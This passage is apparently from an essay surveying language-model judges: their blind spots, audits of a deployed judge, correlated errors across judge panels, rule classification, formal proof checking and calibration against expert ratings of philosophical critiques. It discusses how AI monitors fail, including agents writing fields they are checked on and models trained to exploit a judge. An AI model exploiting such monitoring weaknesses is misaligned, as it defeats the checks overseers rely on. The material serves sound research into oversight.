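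Madiraju also points out that the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. If a reader can infer the deleted step from the rest, passing the solution is defensible. The 95.3% therefore measures insensitivity to omissions and doesn't show that the judge accepts invalid reasoning. Telling the judge to check for missing steps would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study didn't test this. The same ambiguity would arise with arguments, since most good ones leave obvious premises unstated.

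Madiraju had expected judges to be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps, because the same models behave that way when they answer questions. When a model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, it replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it was told that Jones sells each item for $3, which wasn't in the problem either, it calculated a total of $42. A model's weaknesses in answering questions are evidently a poor guide to its weaknesses as a judge.

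Checking a proof one step at a time seems to catch more planted faults than reading it as a whole. *Theoria* (2026) tested both methods on 95 informal proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error, such as a hidden premise, an invented citation or a circular step. The step-by-step system caught 90 of the errors, including 12 that the whole-proof judge missed. The whole-proof judge caught 79, including one that the step-by-step system missed. In an earlier test with 24 proofs, the whole-proof judge missed two errors, both hidden premises. A system that examines every step also has more chances to raise a false alarm, so interpreting these counts requires knowing its error rate on sound proofs.

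A judge can also reject a faulty item for the wrong reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in research claims and gave the same evidence to a fixed program and two language-model judges. The program found all 553 faults, while the judges found 61.8% and 57.7%. On the 447 cases that both judges completed, the judge with the higher overall rate gave the right verdict 415 times but found only 307 of the 484 planted faults. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would have thought it much better at finding faults than it was.

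The partition argument suggests a version of this test for arguments. A tester could write 100 pairs that differ only in whether Aunt Dahlia "knows" or "believes" something, then count how often the judge passes the "knows" version and fails the "believes" version.

But planted faults may not resemble the errors that people and models make. For this reason, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) included proofs by language models, with their natural mistakes, alongside machine-generated proofs with random errors. Someone must also think of an error, such as confusing a report of a belief with a moral claim, before they can plant it.

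### An audit of a deployed judge

An audit can find faults that nobody anticipated, because people reread the judge's actual work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) audited a judge that checked conversations between simulated customers and an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The judge rated each conversation pass or fail on the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall.

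In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 6% to 55%. In a later batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none of them.

The judge had detected more problems than this suggests. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart's contents or with confirming the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice", apparently because no rating fitted better. None of the notes made a conversation fail, because the gate didn't use the judge's ratings or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

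Faults the judge never noticed need a different remedy from faults it noticed but had no field to record. For the second kind, adding a field to the rubric and making the gate use it may be enough. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across all batches belonged to categories the rubric lacked, such as safety and keeping track of the order. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed the problem under brand voice.

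A new field won't help with faults the judge doesn't notice. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of these show up only when one compares different parts of a conversation, such as when an order no longer matches what the customer agreed to three turns earlier. They propose giving the judge a record of how the cart changed, but they haven't tested either remedy.

The zero detection rate reflects the gate's wiring more than the judge's ability. The judge may also have noticed less than its notes suggest, because the researchers sorted the notes by keyword and didn't check each one against a confirmed defect. The test conversations were all for one brand and deliberately included many difficult cases. Human review was imperfect too. When two people independently reread 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8 of these.

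An audit also shows how little a low rate of flagged items means. Zhang and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. If a judge flags a share f of all items, detects a share d of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share w of the sound ones, the true share of faulty items is

(f − w)/(d − w).

Suppose Madiraju's 26B judge flags 4% of a new set of solutions, with w = 0.020. If the faults are invented facts, the judge's detection rate d is 0.293, and about 7% of the solutions are faulty. If the faults are missing steps, d is 0.047 and the estimate is 74%. Both figures are rough because the rates come from small samples. The formula can't give a useful answer for a gate that flags nothing.

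### Correlated errors between judges

Human review is slow, so an alternative is to add a second judge from another company. This helps only if the second judge doesn't make the same mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is expected because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

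Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. Their similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

so if they were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, it would be 0.5. The measure the researchers used, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

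In one study, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

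This limits what a panel of judges can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% if the judges had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict was not close to certain. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed to a medium or high degree on two thirds of the items, so some of the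 judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share.

More recent models show the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three inexpensive 2026 models the items from nine sets of human-rated texts on which the decision model Jev had made its most confident errors. The three models repeated Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to another model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels. With more expensive models as the second judge, the gain was at most 1.7 points. Some of the shared errors may reflect a shared rating convention, though, because Jev and all three models gave lower ratings than people did on most of the sets with graded ratings.

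A second judge's disagreement is a useful reason to doubt the first judge only if it is more frequent when the first is wrong than when it is right. For example, Judge B gave 100 verdicts on reports of moral beliefs, and 35 were wrong. If a second judge disagrees with 13 of the 65 right verdicts, or 20%, its disagreement is useful only if it also disagrees with at least 8 of the 35 wrong ones.

| Errors the second judge repeats | Disagreements where B is wrong | Disagreements where B is right | Share of disagreements where B is wrong |
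|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 35 | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| 28 of 35 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| 34 of 35 | 1 | 13 | 7% |

In the first case, abstaining when the judges disagree removes more errors than right verdicts. In the second, disagreement is uninformative, because B is wrong on 35% of all these items anyway. In the third, where the overlap is about as high as Rao and Callison-Burch found, abstaining on disagreement would withhold 13 right verdicts to avoid one error.

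Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested which pairings of solver and checker work best, using 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters. One model solved problems, and a checker, sometimes the same model, accepted or rejected the solutions. They measured the gain from checking as how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of another family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. Checking also helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

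Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking the work of models from other families. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models share more errors, because a stronger checker makes fewer mistakes overall even if more of the remaining ones are shared. It is therefore better to choose a second judge by how often it corrects the first judge's known errors than by its accuracy or its maker, though this again requires labelled items.

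### Which rules need a judge at all

Some questions don't need a judge. A program can check whether a critique quotes a premise accurately, but not whether the critique succeeds. If models could tell these two types of question apart, a system could send the first type to a program and use the judge, despite its blind spots, only for the second.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested this on 832 conditions, most of them from rules. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled each condition as one that a program can check, such as "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", or one that needs judgement, such as "the disclosure is adequate". The table shows how well pairs of models agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

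| Source | Conditions | Kappa | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut examples | 200 | 0.92–0.99 | Very few |
| EU AI Act and US financial guidance | 231 | 0.20–0.50 | Two models trusted programs too much, two too little |
| Rules for an AI agent that handles credit | 73 | 0.38–0.64 | All four trusted programs too much |

The other 328 conditions were synthetic, with known labels. On the regulations, GPT-4o wrongly classified only 1% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable by a program, the lowest rate of any model. On the credit agent's rules, its rate was 71%, higher than any other model's. This error matters most for abstention, because once a system hands a condition to a program, no judge looks at it and nothing triggers escalation.

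The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because another language model supplied the reference labels for the regulations. Also, only 24 of the credit agent's rules counted as needing judgement, and 20 of those were marked as needing both a program and a judge. When one person labelled 53 financial rules, the models again agreed poorly (0.34 to 0.48), but all four leaned towards caution. The four models are fairly old, although a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later made the dangerous error on 92% of the relevant agent rules.

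More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but the added agreement was unreliable. A rubric with worked examples made them unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them, but they were right on only 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of the conditions on which they had agreed under the original rubric. The 71 conditions were harder, and the examples did help a little, since a majority vote under the original rubric had got only 49.3% of them right. But labelling all 71 as checkable by a program would have been right 74.6% of the time.

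#### Why a reference judge failed as a test

Rhodes first tried writing the program each condition seemed to require and comparing its results with a reference judge's on new cases. If the two always agreed, the system would classify the condition as one a program could check.

This test accepted 43 of 173 conditions from the EU AI Act, and 79.1% of those 43 were checkable. But for 16 of them, the reference judge gave the same verdict in every case, so a program could match it without checking anything relevant. All 16 happened to be checkable. Of the other 27, 66.7% were checkable, slightly more than the 62.2% among all conditions on which the judge's verdict varied.

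A program can agree with a judge because both are right or because the program reproduces the judge's mistakes. The test measured how well a program could imitate the judge, so it didn't show whether the condition needed judgement. A stricter agreement threshold wouldn't fix this, because it would only select programs that imitate the judge more closely.

#### COVER

Rhodes's remedy, COVER, first asks the four models which conditions a program can check. If all four agree on a condition, COVER treats it only as a candidate. In the regulations, 97% of these candidates were checkable, but in the credit agent's rules, where the models made the same error, only 83% were.

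For each nominated condition, COVER writes a check that reads certain facts from a record of what the agent did and applies a fixed rule to them. It accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

1. The check doesn't simply hand the whole question back to a model.
2. It reads only fields that the agent can't write.
3. Changing a fact in the record can change the result.
4. Rewording the record without changing its meaning leaves the result the same.

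If a check fails any test, the condition goes to a judge. COVER can also try conditions that weren't nominated, if the budget allows.

The second test catches a mistake that the models make easily. One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The models can mistake this for a rule they can check by looking up the field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so its value only shows what the agent claimed.

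On the 73 agent rules, COVER rejected five of the seven conditions that the four models had wrongly nominated. But it accepted only 20 conditions, 17 of them correctly, while unanimity alone accepted 41, 34 of them correctly. COVER's precision was 85% instead of 83%, at less than half the coverage. Rhodes had hoped for higher precision at similar coverage and reports that COVER did not achieve this. The test also used just 36 invented records.

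Some wrongly accepted checks still depended on a model's judgement. One used the fact "agent gave restructuring advice", which a model had to extract from the conversation. Rhodes had the model extract such facts five times, but on the 20 conditions tested, the consistency of its answers didn't separate checkable conditions from the rest. The model made the same judgement each time, much as Yax and colleagues' models reliably picked the same wrong option. COVER also can't detect whether a check covers everything the rule requires. For example, one check covered only one of its rule's three requirements.

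### Retrieval

Retrieval can catch a false premise that a judge would accept because the reasoning reads well. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning chain that correctly names Qatar as the host of the 2022 World Cup, then calls Dubai the capital of Qatar and concludes that the answer is Dubai. The conclusion follows from the second step, but almost any document about Qatar would contradict that step.

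Zhang, Goel and Ahmad use search results to limit a judge's power, whereas the systems described earlier used them to inform its verdict. A majority vote picks one of several candidate answers, and the judge can overrule that choice only if the judge's preferred answer appears word for word in the retrieved text and the winning answer doesn't. If neither appears but a newly derived answer does, the system uses the new answer.

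On 300 questions from HotpotQA, this rule produced 52 correct answers, compared with 47 for the judge with full control and 46 for a simple majority vote. In a separate test of 30 questions, the judge with full control got 3 right and the majority vote got 6. This is modest evidence that limiting a judge's power can help, because the differences are small and the candidate answers came from small, weak models.

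The rule checks only that the answer appears in the text, not that the text supports it. A page about Qatar might mention flights from Dubai, and that would be enough for "Dubai" to pass. The rule can also reject a correct answer because the page words it differently. Even a better check of support would depend on the source being accurate. It would also do little for Critique 1, where the argument already contained everything needed to spot the mistake.

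### Verification levels and formal proof

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts methods of checking by what they rest on and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem | The answer fits the rule |
| L2 | A known answer or other independent evidence | The proposed answer is correct |
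| L3 | A procedure that can fully decide one property | Correctness, with nothing missed, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same throughout the domain |
| L5 | A method for every possible property | Impossible to achieve |

The step from L2 to L3 matters because a checker can confirm every answer it receives and still miss one that nobody proposed. In one of Yin's tests, a system had to find every value of *a* that gave a function a maximum of 3. The correct answer was 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it worked but could not reveal the missing 0. A program that solves for all the values and compares them with the system's answer does reveal it. Similarly, a judge can confirm that every objection in a list is sound without noticing that the list omits the most serious one.

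Yin puts a second language model at L0 because it may share the first one's errors. That seems too strict, since Kohli's nine judges were worth more than one vote. Applying the levels also takes judgement. Language models that classified the same methods agreed fairly well with one another (kappa of 0.77 to 0.84) but less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). No independent people have tried classifying the methods.

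Formal proof checkers such as Lean reach L4. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules. Fluent prose can't make the program accept an invalid step. But it checks only the formal theorem, so someone still has to decide whether that theorem expresses the original claim.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One Lean version states this correctly, requiring a nonempty set. A second omits that condition and is false for the empty set. A third is trivially true and unrelated to the original theorem, so a proof of it would pass but establish nothing of interest. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, a leading automatic system changed the meaning in 19% of its translations.

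Lean can reject a badly formed translation, but a well-formed one may still express a different claim from the original, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) emphasises. Usually a language model is used to compare the two versions, so the check again relies on a judge. *FaithSieve* (2026) makes that judge stricter by scoring several aspects separately, so that a high average can't make up for a serious fault such as proving the converse. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) lets the judge answer "not decidable" when the original statement is too vague, but instructs it not to use this answer merely because it lacks confidence.

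Even when a theorem is faithful and its formal proof is valid, the original argument may still contain an error, because the formal proof may reach the conclusion by a different route. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) distinguishes proving a statement from following the route of the informal proof. The route is usually what matters when rating arguments.

Aunt Dahlia's argument is short enough to formalise. Let O stand for "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" and B(p) for "Aunt Dahlia believes p". The first premise is B(O), the second is that B(p) implies p for every p, and the conclusion is O. Lean would confirm that the argument is valid, and anyone reading the translation could see that the first premise is B(O) rather than O. But suppose the model translating it made Opus 4's mistake and wrote the first premise as O. Lean would accept that version too, since O follows from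 O, and Critique 1 would then appear to be right.

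## Calibrating a judge when experts have no agreed answer

Finding a judge's errors from outside requires a person or program that can recognise the right verdict. Nobody can do that for questions such as whether insects are conscious or whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, so nobody can count how often a judge is right about them. Researchers have mostly asked the judge to rate how good an argument is instead, and compared its ratings with experts' ratings. This makes calibration possible, but the judge's confidence is then about what experts think, which may not be what its user wants to know.

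### Rating arguments in context

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), on the idea that people can agree about how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than an action's consequences. A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can both call this a sensible objection. If Bob objects instead that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of good and bad are infinite, both can see that this is hard to refute but less central.

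These assessments depend on what Alice wrote. If she limited her claim to finite cases, the second objection is nearly irrelevant. If she already discussed the awkward intuitions, the first objection is weak without further argument. Raters therefore read each critique together with the text it attacks.

Even then, some context can be missing. One of the texts holds that parents who use IVF to have a deaf child do something morally close to making a newborn deaf. The critique of this text appeals to "person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find such views intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong, but it looks weaker to a rater who considers the standard arguments against them. The experts didn't always agree on how much of this background to consider. A fuller record of the debate might help. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy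 Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype, Pensatura, that stores each argument's premises along with a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can then attack that claim directly, which would give a judge a narrower claim to rate.

Cooper and colleagues offer mostly informal evidence for their approach. Few big philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks concentrate on those arguments. In one case from their tests, experts who disagreed about a critique's conclusion still agreed closely on its strength. But when a critique simply denies a contested premise, raters have to take a side in the larger debate.

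The approach also assumes that better ratings of arguments lead to better conclusions. That is plausible, since people usually reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments. But a judge could rate every argument about insect consciousness well and still leave its user unsure how to combine them into a conclusion.

### How the experts rated, and where they disagreed

Cooper and colleagues report that by August 2026, LMCA contained 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the 2025 version, language models had written about half of the critiques. The researchers picked some of these because their best automated judges disagreed about them, so the dataset is probably harder than a random sample.

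The rubric has seven dimensions, of which centrality and strength matter most. Centrality is how much of the position would collapse if the attacked claims were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either one would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason would lower that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength, 1/6, measures how much of the position it refutes. Raters start from this product and adjust the overall rating for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

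The experts couldn't see who had written a critique or how others had rated it, though the style often made it clear that the writer was a language model. When their ratings differed a lot, they discussed the critique and could add a revised rating. The dataset includes the original ratings too, so readers can see what changed after discussion.

In a more careful test, between four and six experts rated each of 52 critiques and then spent 7 to 8 hours in meetings discussing them. Under the rules, they could change a rating only for a reason related to the argument, not merely because others disagreed. The table shows how far various ratings were from the average of the experts' final ratings, on the critiques that all six rated. The distance combines all seven dimensions, with half the weight on the overall rating.

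| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 |

Discussion brought the experts much closer together. The comparison with GPT-5 slightly favors them, because each expert's own final rating is part of the average. If each expert were compared with the average of the other five instead, the experts' final distances would be about a fifth larger, still far below GPT-5's. Before discussion, though, the expert furthest from the final average was about as far from it as GPT-5 was. Current models do better than GPT-5, which came out in 2025.

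Most of the large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a critique needs. By the end, nearly all the ratings of any one critique were within 0.3 of each other, but three disagreements stayed large. In one, the experts found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that only interference by other people can reduce freedom, so poverty doesn't. It uses a comparison between someone born without legs and someone whose government removes their legs at birth. The argument is that both face the same constraint for life, so it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four experts rated this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison.

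In the third case, the argument was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have considered that objection.

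Smaller disagreements can be just as hard to resolve. When two ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3, the experts sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.10, usually had a reason. So a judge that differs from an expert by 0.2 in the middle of the scale may not have made a mistake.

The labels also depend heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The totals imply that at most 679 critiques have a second rating. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more, particularly about arguments that appeal to intuition.

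### Squared error, rankings and correlation

Squared error, the obvious way to compare a judge's ratings with the experts', encourages the hedging described earlier, in which a weak judge rates everything near the middle. How much this helps depends on how weak the judge is. Suppose the judge's ratings have the same average and the same variance, σ², as the experts' ratings, and a correlation of r with them. (A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings lie on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The judge's mean squared error is then

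2σ²(1 − r).

A judge that skipped the reading and gave every critique the experts' average would have an error of σ². The judge that reads the critiques therefore does worse than this unless r is above 0.5. It can lower its error by moving every rating towards the average, so that each keeps only a fraction r of its original distance. The error is then

σ²(1 − r²).

With r = 0.3, the error is 1.40σ² for the original ratings, σ² for the constant rating and 0.91σ² for the compressed ratings. In the 2025 tests, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a constant rating equal to the dataset's average of just over 0.3.

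Compression isn't a trick, since the compressed rating is the better forecast of what an expert will write, but it makes the ratings ambiguous.

Squared error also rewards a judge for matching the average score of the critiques in the dataset. If that average is closer to 0.3 than to 0.6, a judge that always answers 0.3 will beat one that always answers 0.6, even if neither can tell a good critique from a bad one.

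To avoid both problems, Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of critiques of the same text. If the experts' ratings of two critiques differ by d, the judge's penalty is d for putting them in the wrong order, d/2 for rating them equally and zero for the right order. Ranking a critique the experts rated 0.43 above one they rated 0.45 therefore adds a penalty of only 0.02. Moving all the judge's ratings towards the middle no longer improves its score, because their order stays the same. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model in 2025.

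A judge evaluated only on how it ranks critiques can get a perfect score while rating all of them between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a judge can find the best of several critiques, but someone who wants to know whether the best one is any good needs the ratings themselves to be accurate.

Ranking doesn't reward abstention either. The closest a judge can come to abstaining is to rate two critiques equally, which loses half as much as ranking them in the wrong order. This is equivalent to a penalty of c = 1 in the c/(1 + c) rule, so a judge choosing between two verdicts never gains by abstaining.

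LMCA's published scores now use a different measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation reflects the spacing between ratings as well as their order. But dividing all of a judge's ratings by ten would leave its score unchanged, so it also doesn't measure calibration.

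LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. The rest comes equally from ACCoRD, a test of consistency, and DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Because the expert ratings are noisy, they expect that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. It could score about 100 on the other two, so the ceiling for the index is

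0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher. DTBench was already nearly saturated, with Claude Fable 5 getting 98% right, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating around summer 2027.

A score of 73.6 is a position on a scale from random guessing to the highest possible score. It isn't the percentage of a model's verdicts that are right, so it can't be used as a confidence for any single rating.

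### Consistency tests

ACCoRD needs no expert ratings. It asks a model for a probability, asks another instance of the same model for a related one, and checks whether the two can both be right. For example, "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, so the answers should satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.4 and "A and B" a probability of 0.6. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and we can improve them without knowing anything about A or B. The table compares the judge's total squared error with what it would have been if the judge had answered 0.5 both times.

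| What is true | Error with 0.4 and 0.6 | Error with 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A is false | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| A and B are both true | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The consistent answers do better in every case. So if a judge's probabilities are inconsistent, they are worse than they need to be, even on a question that nobody can answer. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. ACCoRD contains almost 14,000 consistency tests of 18 types, all written by language models. The 567 that the researchers checked by hand count towards the index.

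Passing these tests proves much less. A judge that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies the inequality every time. So does a judge with a stable misconception. If it mistakes a report of a moral belief for a moral claim, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia, it might give its mistaken reading a probability of 0.99, and give 0.97 to that reading and a further claim both being true.

Oesterheld, one of LMCA's creators, tested whether consistent judges are also better judges. Oesterheld reworded 398 critiques without changing their meaning and measured how much each model's ratings changed, relative to how much they varied across the whole dataset. Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated with ranking error at 0.38 after one extremely inconsistent model was removed. With that model included, the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most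 consistent models, but its error in the 2025 rankings was 0.173, the same as for random ratings. Rating everything alike can't alone explain its consistency, because the measure corrects for that.

Oesterheld also tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompt and sampling settings to see whether those that made it more consistent also made it a better judge. The correlation was 0.24, so consistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in ranking error. For the older Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was close to zero. The estimates of consistency and ranking error were both noisy, which would weaken any correlation, so more samples might reveal a stronger link. On current evidence, though, selecting prompts for consistency would be a poor way to get a good judge.

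Asking a model the same question again usually gives the same answer. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments from 20 debates. At most 7.75% of the labels differed across three runs, but the best model's agreement with people was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.493). Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since only one crowdworker compared each pair.

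### Order flips as abstention

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) uses consistency as a rule for abstaining. The judge reads each pair of arguments in both orders. If it prefers the same argument both times, that is its verdict. If it declares a tie or its preference changes with the order, the researchers count the result as an abstention.

This approach was tested on 15,000 pairs of short arguments. Crowdworkers' ratings determined which argument in each pair was better. The judges were two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4 billion and 31 billion parameters.

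| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts given | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy where people had a weak preference | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy where people had a strong preference | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The larger judge gave many more verdicts at slightly higher accuracy, so it is the better judge overall. But where people had only a weak preference, it still gave a verdict on more than 80% of the pairs, and those verdicts were little better than chance. Some of these apparent errors will be noise in the human ratings, but a judge calibrated to people's opinions would still be unsure about such pairs. Swapping the order of the pair mostly didn't reveal any doubt in the larger judge, and it declared a tie on only 0.4% of all pairs.

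The researchers then trained the 4B model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. In each dilemma two duties conflict, and a logic program had confirmed that no action could fulfil both duties as the researchers had encoded them. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The training rewarded the answers the model preferred.

Afterwards the model made moral choices more consistently. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgement didn't improve on any of the other tests. When people described a personal conflict, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking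 the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest available premise, the one in the prompt. They found that putting four worked examples in the prompt reduced order flips to 2.1% without training, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

The consistency didn't carry over to the model's other role as a judge of the human-written arguments. It abstained on 47.3% of pairs after training, up from 33.5% before. Its accuracy stayed at about 82% on the pairs it resolved both times.

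The model was small, and the researchers trained it only once in each configuration, so the exact figures could vary. But a similar pattern appeared in two variants of the training. These results are enough to show that someone who monitored only order flips could mistake a model that is less likely to change its verdict for one that judges better.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

Training on the experts' ratings targets the judge's errors more directly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes a version of Qwen 3.6-27B trained on LMCA to rate a critique without reasoning first. The model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities.

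The largest improvement was on critiques that the expert had rated as nearly worthless (0.1 or below). One held-out set included 58 such critiques written by language models. Before training, the model rated them 0.72 on average and gave 29% of them at least 0.9. After training, it rated none of them that high. For 42 equally bad critiques written by people, the share rated at least 0.9 fell from 10% to zero.

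The judge also became better at ranking critiques, which matters because it could have got these results just by rating everything low. Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap in ranking error between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. In a follow-up on one split, training for longer cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053, using only 262 rated critiques.

The judge might still have learned to recognise a style of writing. The original model was more lenient towards model-written critiques, which suggests that it was responding to fluency, although LMCA includes some of these critiques because automated judges overrated them. The improvement persisted on reworded critiques, so memorised wording can't explain it. It was less reliable in Mandarin, where the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five splits, though longer training seemed to fix this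 on the one split where it was tried. A superficial cue could still survive both rewording and translation if, for example, the judge marks down any critique that makes a general complaint without naming a premise.

Even with no failures on 58 critiques, the judge's true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Generating many critiques and keeping the top-rated one would select for those failures. The researchers expect models trained against such a judge to find ways to exploit it.

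This judge could in principle express doubt, because it can concentrate its probability on a few of the ten digits or spread it across many. If the training had used only the average digit, the judge could have produced a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers avoided this by training it towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. A natural next step would be to widen the curve wherever experts disagreed, so that a wide spread might serve as a warning. So far the researchers have evaluated the ratings, but not whether a wider spread accompanies larger errors.

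### What the confidence is about

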